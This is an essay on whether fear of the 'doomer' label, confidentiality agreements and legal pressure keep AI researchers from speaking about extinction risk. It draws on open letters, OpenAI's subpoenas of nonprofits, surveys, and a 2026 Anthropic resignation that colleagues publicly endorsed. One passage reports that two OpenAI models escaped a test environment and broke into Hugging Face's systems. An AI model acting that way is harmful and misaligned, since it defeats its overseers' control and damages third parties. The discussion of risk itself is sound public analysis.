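Twelve days after OpenAI released its former staff from non-disparagement agreements, Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten other current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They openly discussed the subject that attracts the label, listing dangers that included a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". They blamed their silence on confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation, and didn't mention ridicule.

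The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles. A company would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding benefits staff had already earned. It would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. It would let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about a risk after other routes had failed. The signatories agreed that staff should use the anonymous route first, once it existed.

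All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while six of the eight who had left OpenAI or DeepMind gave theirs. Signing exposed both groups to the "doomer" label, so the difference suggests that the current employees feared their employer. But the letter had only thirteen signatories, and one of them, Neel Nanda, signed by name while working at DeepMind.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the whistleblowers' charges thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the agreements might explain the lack of detail, and expected sceptics to see the whistleblowers as more "AI doomers" predicting disaster without evidence. If the agreements were the reason, they made the label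 easier to apply, because the whistleblowers could give only general warnings, without the specific facts that might have persuaded a sceptic.

### Whistleblower law

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was too narrow because it focuses on illegal activity. Bullock and Arnold agreed, saying that California's statute, the most important one for staff at frontier labs, protected only people who reported lawbreaking. They imagined a company whose tests show that a new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and misrepresents the test results. It was highly uncertain whether any of this would be illegal, so an employee who lost their job after telling a government agency might have had no remedy.

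Another lawyer, Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, was more hopeful. Whistleblower Network News reported his view that about 45 states have exceptions to their employment law that would protect someone with a valid concern about a catastrophe. Bullock and Arnold also thought that a court might refuse to enforce a gagging contract against a genuine whistleblower. But even someone who expects to win may be unwilling to face a lawsuit.

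California filled part of the gap with SB 53. Since January 2026 the law has barred frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company who can act on it. Bullock and Arnold noted that Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz reacted favourably to the whistleblower provisions while SB 53 was still a bill, although his firm had fought SB 1047.

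In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and senators of both parties introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect people who reported a "substantial and specific" danger even if their employer had broken no law, and it would void any contract that waived this right. Bullock and Arnold pointed out that it would cover reports to the government or within the company but not to journalists, and that it probably would not cover fears about highly speculative future harms.

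These measures do little for a researcher who wants to tell a newspaper that AI could kill everyone. They protect people who report workplace discoveries to the authorities, and a forecast about superintelligence is usually neither a workplace discovery nor a report to the authorities. The laws could therefore end the silence caused by contracts without reducing the chilling effect of the "doomer" label.

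### The subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI also made legal demands of critics who had never worked there. Elon Musk, a co-founder, was suing the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and several nonprofits had separately criticised its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. One of them, Encode, had co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice and was now working on SB 53. It had filed an amicus brief, a submission from someone outside the case, supporting some of Musk's arguments.

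A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testimony. OpenAI sent one to the organisation Encode and another to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, whom a sheriff's deputy visited as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, dates Encode's subpoena to early August 2025.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces all nine requests. Six had some connection with the lawsuit because they concerned Musk, Meta, other named parties or the bid to buy OpenAI. In the other three, which were much broader, OpenAI asked for the name of every Encode funder with dates and amounts, every document about OpenAI's governance, and every document about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". The last request would have included Encode's private messages to the legislators writing the bill.

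Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, an AI company watchdog, received similar demands. The group had published a 50-page report on OpenAI and organised an open letter about the company's restructuring. Johnston said he would happily have answered a question about Musk's money. OpenAI also wanted communications that would have identified the journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees he had talked to.

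Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, counted at least seven nonprofits that had disclosed subpoenas. Besides Encode and The Midas Project, they were the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Ekō. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. The true number may be higher, because a group too frightened to disclose its subpoena would not appear in the count.

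Kwon said that Encode had sided with Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind the group. He said subpoenas were routine in lawsuits and that the request for "all" SB 53 documents was standard language, which lawyers on each side then negotiate down. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill, but according to Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, OpenAI's policy staff had lobbied against it.

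Kwon's suspicion had some basis, since Musk was a determined opponent and Encode had joined the case on his side. But his suspicion doesn't explain why OpenAI needed every document about a state bill. In August, after seeing how much OpenAI was asking for, a judge in the lawsuit said the court was reconsidering its decision to allow that part of the search for evidence.

Encode objected and handed over nothing. Calvin estimated that free legal help saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project, which had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, also avoided producing most of the material, but then every insurer Johnston approached refused to sell it legal insurance, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said. The subpoenas also threatened people whom OpenAI hadn't named. Johnston's report relied on confidential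 conversations with former OpenAI staff, who had reason to worry that the company would learn what they had said.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the subpoenas "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he referred to the earlier trouble over confidentiality agreements and warned the company against losing public trust again. He used his own name, which no current OpenAI employee had done in the 2024 letter. Kwon said staff were free to disagree with the company about regulation, but Achiam evidently wasn't certain of that.

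### Why Calvin waited

Calvin first gave a full account of the subpoena on X on 10 October 2025, less than two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. He had told the San Francisco Standard about the subpoena in September, but the published story concerned supposed links with Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. He had held back the most damaging part, that OpenAI had also asked for all his communications about SB 53.

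Calvin explained the delay to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. He hadn't wanted the news to be about "Encode and OpenAI fighting" when legislators should be considering the bill's merits. He was also provoked when Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, posted that the company had "worked to improve" SB 53. Calvin remembered OpenAI asking Newsom in a letter to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined certain international frameworks. He thought this could have exempted OpenAI from the bill's main requirements.

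This looks like strategic moderation. Calvin could say whom he was trying to persuade and what he wanted from them, and he spoke once he had it. He then accused one of the world's most valuable private companies of intimidation, which would be odd for someone afraid of being called a doomer. He was afraid of what OpenAI could do to an organisation with three full-time employees, and called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

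He may also have been cautious for legal reasons. According to Kwon, the evidence-gathering stage of the lawsuit had closed by 10 October, so the legal risk had shrunk at about the same time as the bill became law. His September interview counts against this explanation, because he discussed the subpoena while it was still active. Even so, the main evidence for his motive is his own later account, and he may prefer to describe fear as strategy, as most people would.

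None of this was visible from outside, so someone following SB 53 that August would have seen only a safety advocate silent about an extraordinary demand from a company the bill would regulate. After the SB 1047 campaign, they could easily have guessed that the insults had silenced him. Sacks attacked Anthropic on 14 October, four days after Calvin's thread, so someone comparing September with late October might also wrongly conclude that the attack had made Calvin bolder.

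### Telling legal pressure from reputational pressure

| | Exit agreement | Subpoena | "Doomer" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | The person who signs or refuses | The person or group that receives it, and perhaps their sources | Potentially anyone who sounds alarmed |
| Can anyone measure it? | Yes, as the value of the equity | Partly, as legal fees and lost insurance | Rarely, because nobody records the job offer or meeting that didn't happen |
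| When it ends | When the company releases the person | When the recipient complies, or the court or the company drops the demand | No fixed date |

If contracts were keeping former OpenAI staff quiet, more of them should have criticised the company after 23 May 2024, and the open letter published twelve days later fits that prediction. If they were quiet because they feared the label, that date should have made no difference. Subpoenas should mainly quieten the groups that received one and others that fear they are next. The "doomer" label is aimed at the whole field, so it should also affect researchers with no connection to OpenAI.

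Legal costs can continue after a legal demand ends. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) shows that Musk's case was still weeks from trial in April 2026, six months after Kwon had declared the evidence-gathering closed. Insurers had avoided The Midas Project because of its connection with the dispute, regardless of the merits of OpenAI's demand. Even a short delay can be enough to hinder critics when a decision is pending. Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to bury its critics in paperwork while the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided whether to approve the restructuring. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* reports that OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025.

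The evidence from that same month is the hardest to interpret, because Sacks's attack and Kwon's defence of the subpoenas came within days of each other. Many of the nonprofit leaders Zeff contacted that week would talk only anonymously, to protect their groups from retaliation. They may have feared a subpoena, a hostile White House or a nervous donor. "Retaliation" suggests something more concrete than an insult, but Zeff doesn't separate the leaders who feared OpenAI from those who feared Sacks.

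## What researchers said off the record and on it

If researchers fear the "doomer" label as the nonprofit leaders who talked to Zeff feared retaliation, they should sound more alarmed when they speak anonymously. Nobody seems to have collected both anonymous and named statements from the same researchers. The closest substitutes are a journalist's private interviews at frontier labs, interviews that safety researchers gave by name, and surveys that report percentages without naming respondents.

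### Private conversations at the labs

Jasmine Sun writes about Silicon Valley's culture in a newsletter and for The Atlantic. For one project, she interviewed researchers from frontier labs, some of them friends and others strangers, for an hour each. She asked them off the record about AI's effects on the world and how hopeful they were. She described the interviews to Qureshi, the host of a podcast by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in an episode recorded on 4 June 2026.

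Sun asked the researchers what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs and rarely thinks about AI. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, admitted they had no idea. Most people she knew in the industry expected AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years. She added that many lab researchers put the chance of AI killing everybody at around 10%.

This is useful evidence of what people at the labs believe, but a chilling effect also requires them to say something milder in public. Sun can't show that they did, because she promised them anonymity. The worries they described were also already public, since Amodei had published long warnings about both unemployment and extinction five months earlier. A researcher who shares those worries but has never voiced them publicly may be afraid, may have an employer who doesn't let staff talk to the press, or may never have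 been called by a journalist.

Some of the most startling private remarks came from people who worried too little about what happens to humans. At a conference workshop, one man told Sun that everyone there was worried about humans after AGI, while he was more worried that "the monkeys," meaning people, would still be in charge. Another influential figure said he cared more about what AIs would do with each other in 1,000 years than about what happened to humans next year. Sun thought these views were rare. But anyone who held them would have at least as much reason as a doomer to keep quiet in public, so anonymous remarks won't necessarily express only hidden alarm.

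Sun also said executives face pressure to sound more worried than they are. Good researchers are scarce and many of them care about safety, so an executive who doesn't care may pretend to care in order to recruit them. She thought this was arguably true of many of Altman's statements.

She didn't say how many people she had interviewed, and she didn't mention asking them whether they were afraid to speak. She had met some of them socially. Her account is good evidence that the belief exists inside the labs, but it is little help in estimating how common it is.

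### The label and the choice of a career

Sun had written about the word "doomer" the year before in jasmi.news' *are you high-agency or an NPC?*, a half-joking glossary of Silicon Valley slang. She called a doomer "the lowest-status thing a person can be". She argued that the Valley's quarrelling factions agree that technology drives progress, that brilliant individuals need freedom from bureaucrats, and that markets work better than anything else. Doomers seem to doubt all three.

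On the podcast she narrowed this claim, saying the stigma was strongest among venture capitalists and start-up founders and weaker at the AI labs, where many employees are doomers themselves. Most safety researchers work at labs, universities or nonprofits, so their colleagues and employers are often not the people most hostile to doomers.

The label could still matter earlier, when people are choosing what to work on. Sun pointed to a fashion for "vice signalling", in which founders advertise how little they care about the consequences. One start-up, Mechanize, promises to automate all human labour, and another, Cluely, used the slogan "Cheat on everything". If this looks bold, she argued, calling caution "doomery" keeps impressionable young people out of safety work.

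Sun's argument is plausible, but her examples are mostly about money. A friend doing a PhD in AI at Berkeley told her that about half the cohort had decided to graduate early for jobs at AI labs and had chosen dissertation topics to suit. She had also watched independent writers and policy advocates leave for the labs. Many feared ending up in a "permanent underclass" if they didn't own a share of an AI company before AI made their labour worthless. She didn't describe anyone who had turned down a safety job because of the word "doomer".

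If stigma were the main deterrent, technical safety research should suffer along with other work called "doomery", whereas if pay were, the damage should fall on badly paid jobs outside the labs. Sun's impression was that technical safety was doing well. It has money and a professional community, companies find it hard to sell models that misbehave, and pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton give it prestige. People doing this work might "get made fun of a little bit by Marc Andreessen", the co-founder of a16z, but other technical people would respect them.

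She was more worried about policy, academia and journalism, where salaries are lower and there is less support. That fits the pay explanation, though stigma may add to it, because she said that people in journalism and policy mock colleagues who take extinction seriously. She accused Politico of a "witch hunt" for anyone in AI policy with links to effective altruism. Senior people in the media had also told her that Tarbell fellows, journalists whose work on AI a nonprofit supports, were being attacked as shills for Anthropic. Calling a reporter a shill is nearly the opposite of calling them a doomer, but either accusation gives an editor a reason to distrust them.

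The move to the labs can reduce the number of independent voices even if nobody is frightened. A policy advocate who takes a job at OpenAI can still worry about extinction, but Sun thinks the public would be right to treat that person's advocacy as lobbying for the company.

### "Doomer" as an insult in Washington

Sun called "doomer" an "extremely effective insult" in Washington. She said Andreessen and Sacks had persuaded much of the American right that anyone interested in AI safety was a "woke regulator" who wanted Facebook to censor conservatives. Her claim describes an effect on listeners, since Republican staff could stop paying attention to advocates who speak as frankly as ever. She gave no example of an advocate who had gone quiet.

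The effect may also have been fading by the time she described it. Sun visited Washington in early February and late March 2026, mainly to meet labour groups, social conservatives and others who had recently turned against AI. On the first trip, people told her that policymakers thought AI was just a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together without understanding them. By the second, some of the same people said that members of Congress were hearing from worried voters and had to take the subject seriously. She credited Anthropic's Mythos model and its coding tool, Claude Code, with changing many minds. Congressional staff now wanted ideas about what to do, and she thought there were too few good ones.

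### Twenty people who were not deterred

In December 2025 MIT Technology Review published interviews by Garrison Lovely, the journalist who had accused a16z of lying about SB 1047. His newsletter, Obsolete, reproduces the opening in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, at what looked like a bad time for them. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users that August, and investors were worrying about an AI bubble. Sacks had announced that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and Sriram Krishnan, also at the White House, had called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

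The best-known interviewees spoke by name and didn't sound chastened. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign its exit agreement, called Sacks's and Krishnan's posts "deranged and/or dishonest". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the argument for worrying had never depended on AGI arriving soon. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought far more people should be working on the problem even if AGI might take 30 years.

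Most of them had nevertheless slightly lengthened their timelines, their estimates of when dangerous systems will arrive, over the previous year. "Thank God we have more time," said Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher. Longer timelines are an honest reason to sound calmer. A researcher who in 2024 expected AGI by 2028, and by late 2025 expected it in 2031, would stop telling audiences that they had four years left and might drop her call for emergency legislation. Someone comparing her speeches would see that she softened soon after the White House mocked people like her, and could easily blame the mockery.

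Fear could also lead someone to announce longer timelines to sound less like a doomer. But someone trying to placate the White House would be unlikely to call its advisers deranged, and Toner stressed how much timelines had shortened over the long run, from many decades to somewhere between a few years and 20.

We can learn little from Lovely's interviews about people with less protection. Hinton, who was among the 20, had a Nobel Prize and had left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Russell was a well-known professor. Kokotajlo had already risked his equity to keep his right to speak. If the label had silenced half of a field of 200 safety researchers, a reporter could still find 20 who were undeterred, because the silenced half would be much less likely to agree to an interview. The interviews are good evidence that the attacks of 2025 failed to silence the field's leaders, which matters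 because politicians and journalists mostly hear from them.

### Larger groups on the record

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. Its signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Two years earlier, all four people who signed the "right to warn" letter while working at OpenAI did so anonymously.

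Signing had probably become safer, because a company can't easily punish an employee for joining its own chief scientist and more than a thousand others. The statement was also cautious. It didn't mention extinction, and it called for the ability to slow down later, which many people who dislike the word "doomer" could accept. The signatures therefore show that lab staff would publicly discuss losing control of AI as part of a group, but not how many would have signed a blunter sentence alone.

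Pessimism is also easy to find in long interviews. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, a popular series of conversations with scientists and executives. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 were optimistic and 16 were neutral. A single guest could supply several conclusions, and the host chose the guests.

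Koçak and colleagues also found that, across all topics, speakers gave slightly more premises for pessimistic conclusions than for optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47. They suggested that pessimists may have felt compelled to argue at greater length. If so, the effect of expecting disbelief would be mild, and it would make people say more. But a disaster nobody has seen may simply take more steps to explain than a benefit that is easy to imagine. The researchers warn that the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that convinced them.

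### What surveys can say about private belief

The latest large survey of AI researchers took place in 2024, but its results appeared only in September 2026. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it in a similarly severe and permanent way, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

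Over half of 1,580 is about 800 people, which suggests that a researcher who publicly says "10%" is stating an ordinary view in the field, even if listeners find it extreme. Hardly any of the 800 are known for warning about extinction, but that alone doesn't suggest they are hiding anything, since most academics never talk to a newspaper about any subject.

The earlier survey in the series makes a rough comparison possible.

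| Survey | When | Who answered | What they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) | 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction |
| Grace's team, as reported by Alexander | 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment |
| O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?* | June to July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry |

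The range in the first row is wide because Grace's team asked about extinction in several ways. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one version went to 1,321 people, with a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave much higher numbers. The change from "38% to 51%" to "over half" may reflect a real increase in worry, or a difference in wording or in who replied.

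Results can depend heavily on who replies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports asking an audience at Harvard a slightly altered version of the question before a talk on the subject. The mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' figure. The respondents were largely self-selected, as were Lovely's interviewees, who had agreed to talk.

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction. They argue that the question treats researchers as forecasters, hides how uncertain they are, and leaves no room for other concerns. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Grace, who has led the survey series since 2016, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate her method because they misunderstand it.

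The London team instead used an open question to ask researchers what one thing most worried them about AI. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Another 4% named alignment and control, which overlaps with the fear of losing control of AI. The team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed responses from only about 4% of them so, like Grace's, this sample may not be typical.

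The two surveys are compatible, since someone can think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. But a person who really feared that 10% chance would probably put it first. Many researchers may write down 10% when a survey includes the question and seldom think about it otherwise. If one of them talks to a journalist about chatbots inventing facts and doesn't mention extinction, they aren't censoring themselves. Subtracting the number of public doomers from the number of researchers who tick 10% would greatly overstate self-censorship.

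Some of the ridicule also comes from inside the field. About 5% of the London respondents worried most about hype. One complained of people who talk about AI as if "we lived in a sci-fi movie", and another dismissed rogue superintelligence by comparing it to the film computers HAL 9000 and Skynet. Neither is known to have a start-up to protect from regulation. A colleague who avoids mentioning extinction at a conference may be anticipating their scorn, and would do so even if Sacks had never used the word "doomer".

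Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, Grace's respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. Opinion has probably moved towards caution, though different surveys reach different people, and wanting to slow down isn't an estimate of the chance of extinction.

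This evidence cannot show whether the attacks of October 2025 silenced anyone, because both 2024 surveys came before them and no one has since asked a comparable group the extinction question. Asking it again would show what researchers believe, but not whether they say so openly. No published survey seems to ask AI researchers whether they have kept quiet about the technology's dangers for fear of how people would react. Kempner's questionnaire for health researchers could serve as a model for one.

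So far, the evidence that researchers are more worried in private than they sound in public consists largely of what insiders report about each other. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes the most widely read example, a post by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible".

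## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who agreed in public

Coxon's remark about how his senior colleagues talk to the press was in one of seven posts he made on X on the evening of 8 September 2026. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that he had resigned from Anthropic that day after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself.

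In his third post, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. He said the executives and senior researchers who try to sound sensible in interviews are the same people he had heard express fear in private. He didn't name anyone or say at which company he had heard them.

### What Coxon gave up

Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He thought fixing this might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, and he urged other researchers at the labs to ask for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work.

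Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their first equity vests. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he left after four, so he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This mattered because the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and some people suspected that talk of an all-powerful technology was advertising. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but accusing that company of recklessness was unlikely to raise its value. He also said he was leaving the industry, so he had less need than his former colleagues to stay on good terms with an AI company.

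Coxon's short time at Anthropic made him easy to dismiss. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, quoted in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), was surprised that Coxon could be so sure after "six weeks on the job". Even four months is a short time to learn what a company's executives say in private. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety so far, but worried about the corners it would have to cut under pressure.

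In the same interview he called the word "doom" "kind of silly" and pointed out that serious industry leaders had said publicly that human extinction was possible. He evidently objected to the word but was willing to be known for the belief. His point about the leaders is in tension with his third post. If they had already said this publicly, they weren't hiding it, although they may have used calmer words in public than at work.

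### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger replied 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, according to the times Zeteo reproduces. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research into making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

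Hubinger's claim was narrower than many readers assumed. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that he clarified he considered today's models low risk and was worried about future systems that might become far more capable by repeatedly improving themselves. The figure was his own estimate, and it covered a decade that runs well past the end of the 2020s, the period Coxon had in mind.

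Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also wrote a thread. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Marks said AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that researchers had no reliable way to align the systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

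Others spoke out within three days. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who had previously worked at Google DeepMind, said that Coxon's view was common among her peers. Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of everyone surviving. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said that thinking about how to stop AI from killing everyone had been his day job. Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board that week, expected that humanity would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment, and that most people could then die. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know what probability to put on "literal extinction", but found the pace of development terrifying.

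Marks and Wang both said they were writing in a personal capacity. That disclaimer separates their views from their employer's, but it doesn't stop anyone from calling them doomers, so if they were being careful, it was about Anthropic rather than the label. Hubinger's post shows little sign of either worry, since it mentioned extinction and said that the company had no plan.

The colleagues who publicly agreed with Coxon were also a self-selected group. A researcher who put the risk at 1% had much less reason to reply to him, and the reply would have attracted less attention. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing. He accepted that a substantial group of lab employees agreed with Coxon, but wasn't sure they were a majority.

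### Anthropic's response

Anthropic didn't comment the day after the resignation. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that a spokesperson then said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks". The spokesperson pointed to the company's tests for dangerous abilities and its policy on when to slow down. The spokesperson didn't contradict Hubinger, but also didn't mention that he, the company's head of alignment science, thought it had no plan for the hardest part of the problem.

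Amodei was much blunter. On 12 September he published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his view that spending even an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. On 13 September he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

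The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, compared Coxon's and Amodei's proposals and found that the two men agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. To paddo, Amodei therefore gave up nothing by agreeing with Coxon. His agreement may still have mattered to Anthropic's staff. An Anthropic researcher considering a similar post on 14 September knew that the chief executive had just sided with Coxon, which Hubinger, Marks and Benton could not have known when they posted.

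### The letter six weeks earlier

Lab employees had already begun to speak together over the summer, before the September posts. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter about building the tools to slow automated AI research, had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) found 1,324 a few days later. Amodei and Clark signed it. The letter appeared after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Coxon told Wired that this break-in had helped spur him to speak out.

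The July letter left out extinction, whereas Hubinger, Marks and Turner wrote about it directly in September. A letter for more than a thousand people has to use words that all of them accept, while a post needs to satisfy only its author, so the difference does not prove that staff softened their message in July and stopped pretending in September. Someone who thought the chance of extinction was 10% could sincerely sign the July text, because what it said was true.

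The letter also asked Washington for help. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement among the labs that they might need to slow down, and a belief that no single company could risk doing so alone. People seeking help from an administration that had mocked "doomers" had a practical reason to ask for tools without mentioning the end of humanity. Leaving it out for that reason would be strategic moderation.

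### Why this warning spread further

By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts. Fewer than 169 million people saw it, because one person can produce several views, but it still had far more views than earlier warnings. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared Coxon's resignation with similar departures.

| Who left | When | The warning | Reach |
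|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google | May 2023 | A 10 to 20% chance of an AI catastrophe | Interview with The New York Times |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million views |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | The labs were "gambling with our lives" | 169 million views in five days |

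Coxon's post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's, though Leike had been far more senior. Hinton, who was better known than any of them, had left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI, which suggests that his job had held him back more than any fear of ridicule.

Lichtenberg thought the public had become more willing to listen, partly because of anger at AI data centres. These were hardly a political issue in 2023, but several pollsters found that opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said building them quickly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills. People angry at AI companies over their bills may be quicker to believe those companies are reckless in other ways.

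But the timing supports this explanation only loosely, because Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. It also doesn't explain why the July letter spread so much less than Coxon's posts, since data centres were already unpopular when the letter appeared. The same objection applies to Lambert's explanation, that the summer's break-ins and AI's mathematical discoveries had made it possible for a single event to set off a large public reaction. Both changes probably helped, but both were largely in place by late July.

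Coxon's thread had several advantages over the letter, which had requested "technical and governance tools". He was one young man saying something frightening in plain words, and he had prepared the press. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story 18 minutes before his thread, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. Lambert called this opportunistic coordination with the media, which he considered normal and not a conspiracy, and doubted that anyone involved had expected the result.

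Hubinger's reply brought renewed attention to the story, with 40.2 million views by 10 September, compared with 24.1 million for the post it endorsed. paddo argued that the replies made Coxon's resignation different, because earlier leavers had met silence from their former colleagues. The early timing of Hubinger's reply fits this argument, although the thread may already have been spreading fast enough to draw attention to any reply.

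Lichtenberg also offered a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it, whatever the evidence. Someone who sees Coxon's post on Tuesday, a television interview on Wednesday and a senator's reaction on Thursday may feel that three sources have confirmed the danger, when all three go back to the same thread. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the claim may still be true, but 169 million views don't make Coxon more credible than Sharma.

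### Whether staff had been holding back

paddo adopted a different term from Zvi Mowshowitz, "preference cascade". Here people already share a belief but keep it to themselves until they see others express it, and each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. An availability cascade creates belief, and a preference cascade reveals it.

Lab researchers held this belief before September. Jasmine Sun reported in June that many of them privately put the chance of AI killing everybody at around 10%, close to the figure Hubinger later gave under his own name. So the staff who replied to Coxon probably didn't get their fear from his thread. But showing that they had been suppressing it would require knowing what they had been willing to say earlier.

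Zeteo said the colleagues wrote as if they "had been holding it in" and asked what had taken them so long. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, called Hubinger's post a move "no public relations team would have signed off on". Employees probably feel some pressure not to make statements that public relations staff would consider blunders.

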